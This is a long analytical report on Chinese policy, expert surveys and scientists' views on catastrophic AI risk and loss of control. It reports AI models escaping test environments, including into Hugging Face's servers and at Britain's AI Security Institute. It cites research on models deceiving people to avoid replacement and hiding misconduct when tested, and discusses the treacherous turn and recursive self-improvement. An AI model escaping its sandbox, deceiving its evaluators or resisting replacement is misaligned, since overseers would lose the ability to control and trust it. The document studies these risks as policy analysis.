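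The November warning looks like a considerable change of tone from the same publisher's earlier texts. In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in *Red Flag Manuscripts* that AI is neither mysterious "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box (*人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, 2026). He thought that panic about machines replacing people came from misunderstanding the technology and could lead to strategic misjudgment. In his Marxist account, AI is a new tool of production, an extension of human labour and intelligence, with no independent consciousness, values or moral responsibility. The following month, *Qiushi* itself ran a commentary under the pen name "Wen Ping" titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool", 2026).

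Nine days later the tone on *Qiushi*'s website was already different. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), compared the models to a student who runs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. The author's name sounds exactly like 忠言, "honest advice", and may also be a pen name.

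Zhong explained the incident with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and which gradually turns the whole Earth into them. Such a system acts without malice, removing whatever gets in the way of its task. Zhong concluded, as an AI safety researcher might, that even if every sentence a model produces is safe, its overall behaviour may not be, because hundreds or thousands of small operations can add up to a course of action that no designer imagined. Zhong cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, as well as the objections of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and then reported a growing view that the risk is real and no longer science fiction.

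This argument connects Yang's article to the November warning. Yang dismissed the danger partly because AI has no will of its own, but Zhong's paper-clip machine is dangerous without one. A Party writer can therefore keep the Marxist description of AI as a tool and still accept that it might threaten everyone, although calling it a tool is then less reassuring than Yang intended.

Zhong nevertheless rejected any refusal to develop or use AI. Zhong blamed the incident on the American preference for leaving AI to the market, and argued that the European Union regulated too strictly for innovation. In August, however, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times reports. Models from both countries had now evaded their testers' controls, which suggests that the problem has less to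 do with a country's economic system than with what the models can do.

Sheehan's claim about language is also open to question. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper, 人民日报 (2026) (*People's Daily*), printed a conversation about the safety of superintelligence between the journalist Peng Fei and the AI ethics researcher Zeng Yi. Zeng said that it would be better to slow down slightly and build solid foundations for safety than to rush and lead humanity into irreversible disaster. His willingness to accept a slower pace went further than the *Qiushi* article in one respect, but the opinion appeared under his name, so readers could attribute it to him. An expert commentary on the CAC's website had also mentioned risks to human survival when explaining the second edition of the safety framework. The idea that AI could threaten humanity was therefore familiar in official publications by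 November, and the *Qiushi* article added the journal's standing to it.

On policy, the evidence from the weeks after the article favours the more cautious reading. Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen three days after it appeared. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's short record of the meeting gave little further detail. Late in the month, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, in the Party-owned tabloid Global Times, mocked an American prediction that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its companies. It repeated the familiar combination of rapid development and "secure and controllable" AI.

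In December Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected limits on AI based merely on "one fear or another". But he would restrict systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the parameters their designers set, according to 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026), which takes his remarks from the South China Morning Post via the Russian news agency TASS. If the *Qiushi* warning is right, an intelligence explosion would produce such systems. Gao and those who want a slower pace would then disagree about whether a regulator can recognise such a system before it is too late to restrict it.

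### Chen Yixin's essay

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, heads China's main civilian intelligence agency. In an essay of 13 September 2026, he listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. He wanted tighter Party control over AI and stronger government oversight.

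The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) reports Chen's warning that hostile forces could use AI to make fake video and audio for propaganda against China. A fabricated clip of Xi or another senior official could spread at once and cause unrest. Chen also predicted that armies whose algorithms find and strike targets faster would gain the advantage in war. According to Reuters, he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

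In all of these examples the AI does what somebody wants, whether that is making a propagandist's video or finding an army's target. The danger comes from the person giving the orders, so better control over AI systems would not remove it. Better control might make the danger worse, because a hostile intelligence service also prefers systems that follow its instructions.

Foreign commentators quickly used this to contrast Chinese and American fears. While Americans were afraid of rogue agents, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing had the more immediate fear that AI would help people tear society apart. The contrast is easy to overstate. Chen is responsible for protecting the regime from spies and subversion, so his essay naturally concentrates on those threats. Official concern about loss of control is still evident in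 the safety framework's clause on it and in Xi's demand in July that AI "always remain under human control".

Still, the order of priorities Thorbecke describes matches what the state has enforced. Xi treats control of the internet as a condition of staying in power. In a November 2025 speech to the Politburo, later published in *Qiushi*, he said that a Party that cannot pass the test of the internet cannot pass the test of long-term rule, and that this was no exaggeration. He also asked for graded supervision of new technologies and action against deepfakes, according to etnet's report of the *Qiushi* text. Xi has therefore explicitly endorsed Chen's first worry, and binding content rules address it.

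The two fears also overlap. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system that escapes human control escapes the Party's control too, so even a leadership that cared only about its own survival would have a reason to prevent that. It would have less reason to care about a system that obeyed the Party perfectly but harmed other people. In that case, the Chinese 失控 and the English "loss of control" could lead to different policies.

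### The rules for AI agents

In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The listed security risks are data poisoning (in which an attacker corrupts the information a system learns from), manipulation of algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control".

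The last phrase probably covers far more ordinary events than the scenario in the safety framework, though the two sound alike. An agent that deletes the wrong files or keeps placing orders after its owner has cancelled them is out of control in the operational sense, even though nobody would expect it to seize power. The guidelines also help with the larger danger, because a developer that cannot stop an agent from placing orders has little hope of stopping anything more capable.

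The requirement that users have the final say is hard to meet because an agent may take thousands of steps to complete a task, and few users will check each one. Zhong's argument about small operations also applies, since even a user who approves every step might not notice where the steps are leading. A developer could ask for approval only before important steps, but would then depend on the system to recognise which steps are important.

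### What the documents commit the state to

The agent guidelines place the most direct demands on companies. They come from the regulator that supervises those companies, and they describe abilities that an inspector could ask to see. However, guidelines rank below laws and State Council regulations, and a duty to "improve" an ability does not specify how good it has to be.

TC260 is supposed to turn the safety framework's headings into standards. A developer can ignore the framework without breaking the law, but might break it by ignoring a mandatory standard based on the framework. This makes the standard on risk grading important. If China ever attaches compulsory duties to a given level of intelligence, that standard is a likely place for the threshold to appear.

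Chen's essay creates no obligations for companies either. In a signed article, a minister tells officials what his ministry considers dangerous and supports its later requests for powers and money. Companies can reasonably expect more questions about foreign models and fabricated videos.

The *Qiushi* article commits the state to even less, but it may have a larger effect on what people write. Chinese experts watch official publications for signs of what they are allowed to say. A researcher who writes about human extinction can now cite the Central Committee's journal, which makes it harder for an editor to justify cutting the passage. That protection might not last if a later article takes the opposite line.

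Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework contains the only explicit duty to suspend work, and the framework is voluntary. Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments, and they provide for outside bodies to test open models. But China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates. If a laboratory crossed its own red line, it would therefore have to report itself, or an outside tester would have to notice.

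Legislation could change this. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research on a broader AI law. The law's drafters could take the loss-of-control scenario from the CAC's framework and the duty to suspend from the laboratory's, but they would still have to decide who has the authority to declare that a model has crossed the line.

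## Expert surveys and long-range technology forecasts

China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a sudden leap in intelligence but gives no date. For more than twenty years, other state bodies have asked Chinese scientists when they expect new technologies to arrive, a practice called 技术预见 (*jishu yujian*), "technology foresight". The Ministry of Science and Technology has run a survey every five years since 2002 to help it write the national science plan. The Chinese Academy of Sciences began its own programme in 2003, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering started one with the National Natural Science Foundation in 2015.

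### How a Delphi survey produces a date

Most of these exercises use the Delphi method. The organisers send a list of technologies to many experts, who independently estimate how important each one is and when it will be achieved. The organisers send the list again with a summary of the first answers, and the experts can change their minds. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can disagree with a famous one.

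Suppose nine experts expect a technology to arrive in 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2035, 2036, 2040 and 2060. The median, or middle answer, is 2032. The average is almost 2036, because the 2060 answer pulls it up. Forecasters can measure agreement by the range that covers the middle half of the answers, here 2030 to 2036. If that range shrinks from six years to three in the second round, the experts have moved closer together, though perhaps only because some of them gave in to the majority.

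If a tenth expert answers "never", the median depends on how the organisers treat that answer. It stays at 2032 if they leave the answer out, but lies between 2032 and 2035 if they count it as later than every date. This choice matters most for technologies that many experts think impossible. Japan's science ministry, MEXT, lets respondents choose "will not be realised" or "don't know" as well as a range of years.

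The Academy of Engineering also weights its experts' opinions by how well they know each technology (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *中国工程科技2040技术预见方法体系及其应用*). This reduces the influence of guesswork, but the people who know a technology best often work on it and have reasons to call it important.

### Big data in 2016

The academy's first exercise looked ahead to 2035. *中国工程科技信息与电子领域2035技术预见研究* (An, Li and colleagues, 2017) analyses its results for information and electronics. Although the exercise's second round began about two months after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, none of the technologies the paper singles out has "artificial intelligence" in its name. One of the closest is "big data technology".

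Big data's score for importance as a technology rose from 78.62 in the first round (August to October 2015) to 93.95 in the second (May to July 2016), moving it from 21st place to first. Its score for importance to the economy, society and national defence rose from 84.86 to 94.56. An and colleagues required a "critical applied technology" to rank in the top five on both measures, and big data did.

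Yet the experts also moved its expected date later. An and colleagues think the obstacles had become clearer over the year. For advanced computing, the experts moved the date four or five years earlier, a large change for a forecast covering only the next 20 years.

These changes can't all come from experts reading each other's answers. The rounds were nearly a year apart, and the organisers had cut the list for this field from 51 technologies to 39. Experts also rated China's research on networks linking satellites and ground stations about a third higher in the second round, which An and colleagues attribute to the state's internet strategy and major research projects.

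If experts' ratings follow policy, planners who consult them will partly get their own priorities back. The organisers had also built the first list mainly from recent foresight exercises, especially the science ministry's, and looked for technologies that met China's strategic needs. The academy's project team reports in *愿景驱动的中国工程科技2040发展战略研究* (2024) that its successive studies informed the science plans for the 13th and 14th five-year periods and the long-term plan for 2021 to 2035.

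Because such a list consists of goals, experts could say that a technology would arrive late or matter little, but had few chances to say that China would be better off without it.

### What the engineers expected

*中国工程科技2035技术预见研究* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reports on the whole 2035 exercise, which covered 11 fields from energy to public security. The academy began a second study, with a 2040 horizon, in 2021.

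| | 2035 exercise | 2040 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | More than 800 | 922 in the second round |
| Answers in the second round | 29,542 | 26,907 |
| Expected dates | Mostly 2024–2027 in China | More than half before 2028 worldwide |
| China's expected lag | 4–6 years | 0–4 years |

In the first round of the 2040 exercise, the organisers invited 7,025 experts and 2,362 took part. In the second, they invited 9,839 and 2,925 took part, but each expert answered for only about nine technologies, so each technology received only about 29 answers on average. The organisers found most of the experts through their earlier database, the academy, the science foundation and recommendations from colleagues, while some volunteered online. In the second round of the 2035 exercise, about three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research institutes, so at most about a quarter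 came from companies, which now build most of the leading AI models.

Most of the 2035 exercise's 2024 to 2027 window for China has passed. Zhou and colleagues describe a review of the old list in which experts thought about 17 percent of the technologies should be left off future lists and about 20 percent needed changes. These figures don't show how many forecasts came true, because the experts also considered changes in strategy and a technology's future importance. Japan has checked its forecasts more directly and found that 62 to 73 percent of the technologies in each of its first seven surveys were eventually realised. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that China has rarely done such evaluations.

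The commentary on the 2040 results describes AI as moving toward "AI+", the use of AI to solve problems in particular fields. The State Council published its plan of that name a year later. The commentary also says that brain science and brain-inspired computing could produce "super-brain" chips and brain-like robots. It does not discuss AGI or superintelligence. It compares China's research level with that of five years earlier, which suggests that the experts answered around 2021, before ChatGPT.

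The 2040 questionnaire let respondents choose 危害性或伦理性风险 ("harmfulness or ethical risk") as one of ten factors that might hold a technology back. This option was new, as were scientific breakthroughs still needed, foreign restrictions and economic feasibility. Harm therefore counted as an obstacle to development, alongside a shortage of money. An expert who expected a technology to succeed and then injure people had no obvious place to say so, except perhaps in the open questions. Zhou and colleagues name investment, talent and industrial capacity as the main constraints across all fields.

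Some of the academies' other forward-looking texts make even fewer claims that could turn out wrong. In July 2025 the Academy of Engineering listed nearly 300 technologies it expected to become "hotspots" within five to ten years, according to China Daily's *Chinese Academy of Engineering unveils list of key emerging AI technologies* (2025). A technology only has to attract attention to become a hotspot, and being on the academy's list helps it do so. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国信息科学2035发展战略* sets research priorities and recommends policies to secure China's advantage in global competition, so it is closer to a plan than a forecast.

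### Superintelligence by 2049

A group of scientists made much bolder forecasts in *Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049*. Yang Yuliang, a member of the Academy of Sciences and former president of Fudan University, presented it at the Tengchong Scientists Forum in Yunnan on 6 December, probably in 2025. In *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049*, ruima summarises the 91-page English edition and describes it as the view of one organised group, with no official status.

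The first of its ten visions is the path from AGI to superintelligence. The others are general-purpose robots, flying cars, digital copies of the physical world, quantum computing, an internet of AI agents, new materials, nuclear fusion, "programmable" health, and settlements in space and the deep sea. The three most closely tied to AI have these milestones:

| Vision | 2030 | 2035 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
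| AGI to superintelligence | Early AGI prototypes in core industries | Partial self-evolution; major changes in employment | AI surpasses the human brain |
| Robots | Wider practical use | About 30 percent of households begin considering a purchase | As common as smartphones |
| Internet of agents | More than 200 billion agents | 6G and global satellite coverage | Trillions of agents |

Like those in the State Council's plans, the dates follow the political calendar, in which 2049 is the centenary of the People's Republic. Superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in that particular year, so the order of events probably deserves more attention than the years.

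The Tengchong paper also argues that AGI requires self-evolution, which can't emerge in a purely digital environment. An AI would have to act in the physical world, feel force and temperature, and learn by trial and error. If this is right, it rules out much of *AI 2027*, where the explosive progress comes from AI systems doing research inside data centres. The speed of robots and physical experiments would limit progress, and people would have more time to notice trouble. But AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments on computers, and it isn't obvious why a system would need to feel temperature to do that well.

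They picture a comfortable, highly automated society. Doctors detect disease five to ten years earlier, AI tutors adapt to each child, and software agents handle errands. Fewer people own cars, which frees land for parks. Much of this resembles the intelligent society in the State Council's plan, except that the State Council never mentions superintelligence.

ruima was struck by how little hesitation the authors show. They don't call for a pause or spend much time on whether anyone should build superintelligence, and their concerns are mainly privacy, dignity, inclusion and "technology for good". According to ruima, they assume that these technologies will keep advancing and that the useful debate is about how to shape them. Still, a machine that surpasses the human brain raises the question of who could correct it, and "technology for good" is not much of an answer.

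### Can strong AI be built, and should it be?

Zeng Yi, who told *People's Daily* that a slightly slower pace would be safer, surveyed Chinese respondents on these questions. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the survey, which ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021. Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" for both AGI, which they defined as AI that can do everything humans can, and superintelligence. They posted the questionnaire publicly, shared it through the messaging app WeChat and received 1,032 valid responses, about 29 percent of them from AI researchers and developers.

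In the survey, 77.13 percent of respondents answered yes to "Do you think Strong AI should be developed?", and 68.41 percent said that it poses existential risks to humans. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent held both views. The two views are compatible, because a respondent could call a risk existential while thinking it very unlikely. The survey had no question about how likely the risk was.

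More than 76 percent of the AI researchers and developers in Zeng and Sun's Chinese survey thought strong AI was achievable. Zeng and Sun compare this with Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey of 80 fellows of AAAI, an international association of AI researchers, in which 75 percent thought superintelligence was achievable. The shares are almost the same, but Etzioni questioned distinguished specialists, while anyone with the link could answer the Chinese survey. Zeng and Sun's question also included AGI, which is easier to achieve than superintelligence.

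In Zeng and Sun's survey, the most popular date for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". They also report that 89.08 percent of respondents chose a date, counting every option from the earliest to "after 2120". Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, misread this figure as meaning that around 90 percent expected strong AI only after 2120, which would make Chinese respondents look far more sceptical than they were.

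Zeng and Sun draw a doubtful conclusion from their 89.08 percent figure. They compare it with a 2018 survey by Toby Walsh, in which the 90 percent mark for AI researchers fell around 2109, and infer that Chinese expectations are somewhat later. But the 89.08 percent figure doesn't correspond to a particular year, because "after 2120" has no end date. It mainly shows that about 11 percent did not choose a date.

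The survey also included 63 people with honours from Chinese scientific bodies. Zeng and Sun asked them which animal's level autonomous AI could reach by 2030, with "autonomous" meaning able to adapt to challenges in its environment. About 21 percent chose the fruit fly, 16 percent the rat, and 4.84 percent (about three people) humans. The AI agents that escaped test environments in 2026 did adapt to their surroundings, but those were computer networks rather than the physical environments animals live in, so comparing the agents with animals can't settle whether the three who chose humans were right.

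### What students fear

In April 2024 Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which train many of China's future officials and AI researchers. Half thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and about a third disagreed. The American organisation Rethink Priorities had found that 67 percent of US adults thought such an outcome at least moderately likely.

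Of the students, 17.32 percent were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, compared with the 68.41 percent in Zeng's survey who thought strong AI posed an existential risk. The surveys asked different questions, so this gap doesn't show that concern fell sharply in three years. Zeng's respondents could assume that strong AI already existed, while the students also had to consider whether AI would ever become that powerful. The students were also answering a question about worry, and people can acknowledge a risk without worrying about it.

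The students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction on a list that included nuclear war and pandemics. American adults had also put AI last on a similar list, so the ranking is weak evidence of a specifically Chinese attitude. The students differed more clearly from Americans over a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, which 35.16 percent of the students supported, compared with 51 to 61 percent of respondents in American polls.

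Of the students surveyed, 85.3 percent agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. Corvino and Li warn that students might hesitate to contradict the state, especially since they had to give their WeChat IDs to collect a small payment. But 82 percent of Americans supported regulation in one of the polls they cite, so the students could have answered this way without fearing the state. On another politically sensitive question, 60.7 percent rejected the idea that AI would develop safely without US-Chinese cooperation.

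Zeng's institute had found a similar combination a year earlier, after an open letter called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Only 27.4 percent of its Chinese respondents supported the pause, according to Corvino and Li. But *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reports that 90.81 percent supported a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model "used in social services". The question covered only models already in use, so a respondent could support the framework and still oppose any limit on training more powerful models.

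## What Chinese scientists have written and signed about catastrophic risk

Several of China's best-known AI researchers have written under their own names about catastrophic risk, in more detail than a questionnaire allows. Some have also signed demands that go well beyond Chinese policy. They disagree with one another, and one of them, Gao Wen, put his name to a 2021 paper that is hard to reconcile with what he told an audience in 2026.

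### A 2021 paper on "strong AI"

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), published in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, was one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of the dangers of AGI. Its seven authors included Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Gao, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. The paper uses the term 强人工智能, "strong AI", which avoids the ambiguity of 通用人工智能, "general AI". The AGI it describes would have consciousness and a worldview, and might become a kind of "machine with a soul".

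Liu and colleagues traced the danger to three sources. The first is that nobody can explain how the models work. Doctors can estimate how often a brain-like computer's diagnoses are right, but they can't tell which factors produced a particular one. The second is the more familiar problem of unreliable algorithms and hardware, as when a European rocket failed because its data had more digits than the hardware could handle. The third is autonomous consciousness that humans can't control. People would design the first version of an AGI, but it could then write the rules for its own evolution, and each improvement would make the next one faster. Their paper described this recursive self-improvement in a Chinese engineering journal five years before *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion.

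To assess the risk, they proposed looking at capability, motive and behaviour:

- **Capability.** They borrowed the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of a landscape in which higher ground stands for tasks that computers find harder, and the sea rises as computers improve. The critical point comes when the water reaches the task of designing AI.
- **Motive.** People can control a weak system, so its motives matter little. Once it surpasses humans, they can no longer be sure that it will keep obeying. Nick Bostrom called this change the "treacherous turn".
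- **Behaviour.** Humans would supervise an AGI roughly as an employer supervises an employee, except that this employee could plan its conduct far better than the employer could check it. Good behaviour in early tests would therefore reveal little about its later reliability.

Liu and colleagues divide the defences into two stages. During research, developers should work out mathematically why models behave as they do, put explicit limits on a system's actions, and run a monitor that can interrupt it. They should also standardise designs, training methods, data and safety guarantees. When AGI is in use, its makers should guard against human misuse and error, having chosen its motives before it became superintelligent. The paper takes four ways of choosing those motives from Bostrom. Developers could write down rules or goals, limit the system's ambitions, start from an agent with acceptable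 motives and make it more intelligent, or specify a process by which the system works out its own values. Liu and colleagues recognised that the simplest approach could easily fail. An AI with the goal of making people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy.

The authors' proposed solutions are less convincing than their account of the problem. As *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* (Logogram) points out, they call evolutionary algorithms a "feasible route" to giving AGI human values, then say in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult. They also want AGI to learn how to learn, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that it should serve humans passively "rather than learning on its own initiative".

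They concluded that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, the default result "will inevitably be catastrophic", so humanity should design a controlled explosion instead. They did not propose giving up AGI, but they complained that Chinese universities and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to AGI safety.

A consulting project of the Academy of Engineering funded this work. The project's title combines 安全 with 自主可控, the phrase for technology that China controls without foreign suppliers. Scientists could therefore study how humanity might lose control of AI in a project whose title also covered dependence on American chips.

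### Statements with foreign scientists

In May 2024 three Tsinghua University professors co-wrote a paper in *Science* with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The three were Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded the university's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR); and Xue Lan, a public policy scholar. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warned that unchecked AI progress could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity" and estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

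They called for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to write rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Developers would have to show that a system keeps risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Governments, they said, should also be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it.

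Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management published a Chinese translation that weakens some of this. Bengio and colleagues want governments to "license" the development of such systems, but the translation uses 管理 ("manage"), which commits a government to much less. The English sentence on what regulators should require begins with whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and the translator left out both. The translator may simply have been abridging, since they shortened other passages too and kept politically awkward ones, such as a warning about pervasive surveillance. The translation keeps the power to halt development, as 暂停 ("suspend").

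The Chinese government has published neither a rule with the automatic triggers the paper describes nor a commitment to spend a third of research money on safety. TC260's planned standard for grading AI risks is the closest to such a rule.

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had already founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, with Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The Oxford statement of October 2023 made the same demand for a third of research spending. In Beijing the following March, Huang Tiejun was among those who proposed red lines, including one against AI copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. In Venice in September 2024, participants called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they asked developers for safety assurances before deployment.

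The Beijing meeting is the one that most plausibly influenced Chinese practice. Sixteen months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines, and the laboratory tested for self-replication, among other dangers. Western companies had already published their own thresholds, so the dialogue may not have been the source.

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), its participants predicted that non-state actors with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly. They asked all states, particularly the United States and China, to recognise the common threat and work to prevent it.

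They wanted thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities that would trigger testing before a model's release and, where necessary, delay the release, under a legal compact instead of voluntary promises. They considered this especially important for open-weight models. They also wanted developers of such models to filter dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. These measures would affect many Chinese companies, which have made open models a large part of their business.

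The London demands are narrower than those in *Science*. A developer could meet all of them and keep training stronger models, because the delay applies only to release. Loss of control appears mainly as a future danger. The demands are also easier for governments to accept. Five months later, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, although that summer's escapes from test environments had given them a more pressing reason to act.

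The official Chinese translation gives different figures from the English text for what is at stake. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿) and tens of millions of lives (数千万).

The broadest demand came in October 2025, between the last two dialogues, when Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed an international statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. No Chinese ministry has adopted the idea, but *People's Daily* discussed the statement respectfully three months later. Its commentator, Peng Fei, called it an appeal to 暂缓 ("postpone") the development of superintelligence. That description is fair if the conditions are eventually met, but it doesn't suggest that the prohibition would otherwise be permanent.

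### Why Zeng Yi doubts human feedback

Peng was interviewing Zeng Yi, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who preferred a slightly slower pace. *People's Daily* published the full conversation on 9 January 2026, and China Daily published English excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026) on 12 February.

Peng asked why superintelligence should be different from earlier technological revolutions, which also caused alarm before people learned to enjoy the benefits and avoid the harm. Zeng answered that earlier technologies were tools. He uses "AGI" to mean a tool as well, one that approaches or matches human intelligence. Superintelligence, he said, would surpass people in every respect and be close to a living thing, with its own consciousness and thoughts that humans would struggle to understand. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify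 the difference into a catastrophe.

He then turned to the standard way of giving a model values, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Zeng thought this would probably fail for superintelligence. He didn't set out the reasons step by step, but his other remarks suggest two:

1. People can only reward what they can judge, and he expected many of a superintelligence's thoughts and actions to be beyond human understanding.
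2. The method relies on the model showing its real behaviour to the people who rate it. Zeng cited research in which current models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid misconduct when they noticed that they were in a test.

He added that models learn from online data full of bad human behaviour, so developers don't start with a blank page.

Zeng was content with repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation for ordinary problems such as privacy leaks and false information. He hoped a superintelligence would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, and so "have morality" instead of obeying rules imposed from outside. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a system that can fake obedience can presumably fake empathy too, and the people checking it would face the same problem that made him doubt human feedback.

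He is more persuasive on cooperation. He said that creating the first superintelligence may not require international cooperation but making it safe for everyone does, and that the world needs an international body with the power to act. In Chinese, he assigned particular responsibility to 掌握先进技术的发达国家, "developed countries that possess advanced technology". China officially calls itself a developing country, so a Chinese reader could take this as aimed at the United States. China Daily instead wrote "countries with advanced AI technologies", which clearly includes China.

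### Spears, shields and control

Huang Tiejun has moved between hope and alarm for a decade. In 2015 he saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" and hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, though he admitted that people might meet devils instead of angels. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. By mid-2025 he was arguing that the right response to risk was to speed up defence, which he compared to building a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear for being too sharp.

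This works only if defences can keep up with new threats, and defenders seldom know in advance which threat is coming. Huang has called for investing as much in handling risks as in development, but he doubted that this would happen. His academy has not done much safety research, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, has committed more resources to his ideas. He wants to move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", with safety designed in from the beginning. His laboratory's plan has three layers. Training first brings a model roughly into line with human values. Researchers then add ways to inspect and correct it, and finally the model learns to examine its own reasoning and values. The laboratory's main example, SafeWork-R1, is less radical than the slogan, because its training resembles what AI companies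 already do.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua doubts that complete control of AI is desirable. He has said that machines need some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, so they can't obey people completely. In 2022 he observed that people had expected to lose control of machines when these approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He was talking about unpredictable neural networks, deepfakes and biased algorithms. At the time, he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. He wanted legal restraints on deliberate misuse, and rigorous evaluation and supervision throughout research, development and use to guard against accidents.

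Zhang Bo has also speculated that fully aligning a language model with humans would require giving it self-awareness, which he thought unnecessary. Liu and colleagues saw machine consciousness as a danger, while Zeng hoped that a self-aware machine might develop a conscience. Chinese scientists who think AI could escape control therefore disagree about whether a more human-like machine would be safer.

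### "Development is paramount"

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI published essays about the pace of AI. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Chinese scientists replied within days at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had also held with Tsinghua in 2023 (HKUST, 2023). The South China Morning Post covered the discussion, and other outlets repeated its account, including International Business Times in *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026).

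Gao Wen told the forum that "development is paramount". He argued that regulators should focus on making systems trustworthy and restrict only those that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Responding to calls for a slowdown, Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI development strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He said AI is an engineering system built by humans, not an uncontrollable natural force, and that engineers know how to make such systems safer. Civil aviation, for example, has strict safety rules and continues to innovate. He wanted mandatory incident reporting, one of the two demands missing from the Chinese version of the *Science* paper.

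Gong's suspicion of the Americans' motives is reasonable, because the leading companies lose least if everyone slows down. Altman said that slowing down had hurt OpenAI competitively, but he would say that whatever his motives. Market forces are not neutral either, because they reward the company that releases first.

The aviation comparison proves less than Gong wanted, because aircraft manufacturers must satisfy a regulator before carrying passengers, and authorities ground whole fleets after a serious fault. Bengio and colleagues cited aviation when they argued that AI developers should have to prove their systems safe. Engineers can also explain why a wing holds, whereas Gao's own co-authors had described AI as a black box whose workings people can hardly examine. Knowing that humans built AI is therefore only limited reassurance.

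Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits, which is a problem for Gao's rule. According to DonanımHaber, he also thought that recursive self-improvement had already begun, but he didn't conclude that development should slow. Two years earlier, he had argued in a co-authored paper that governments should be ready to halt development.

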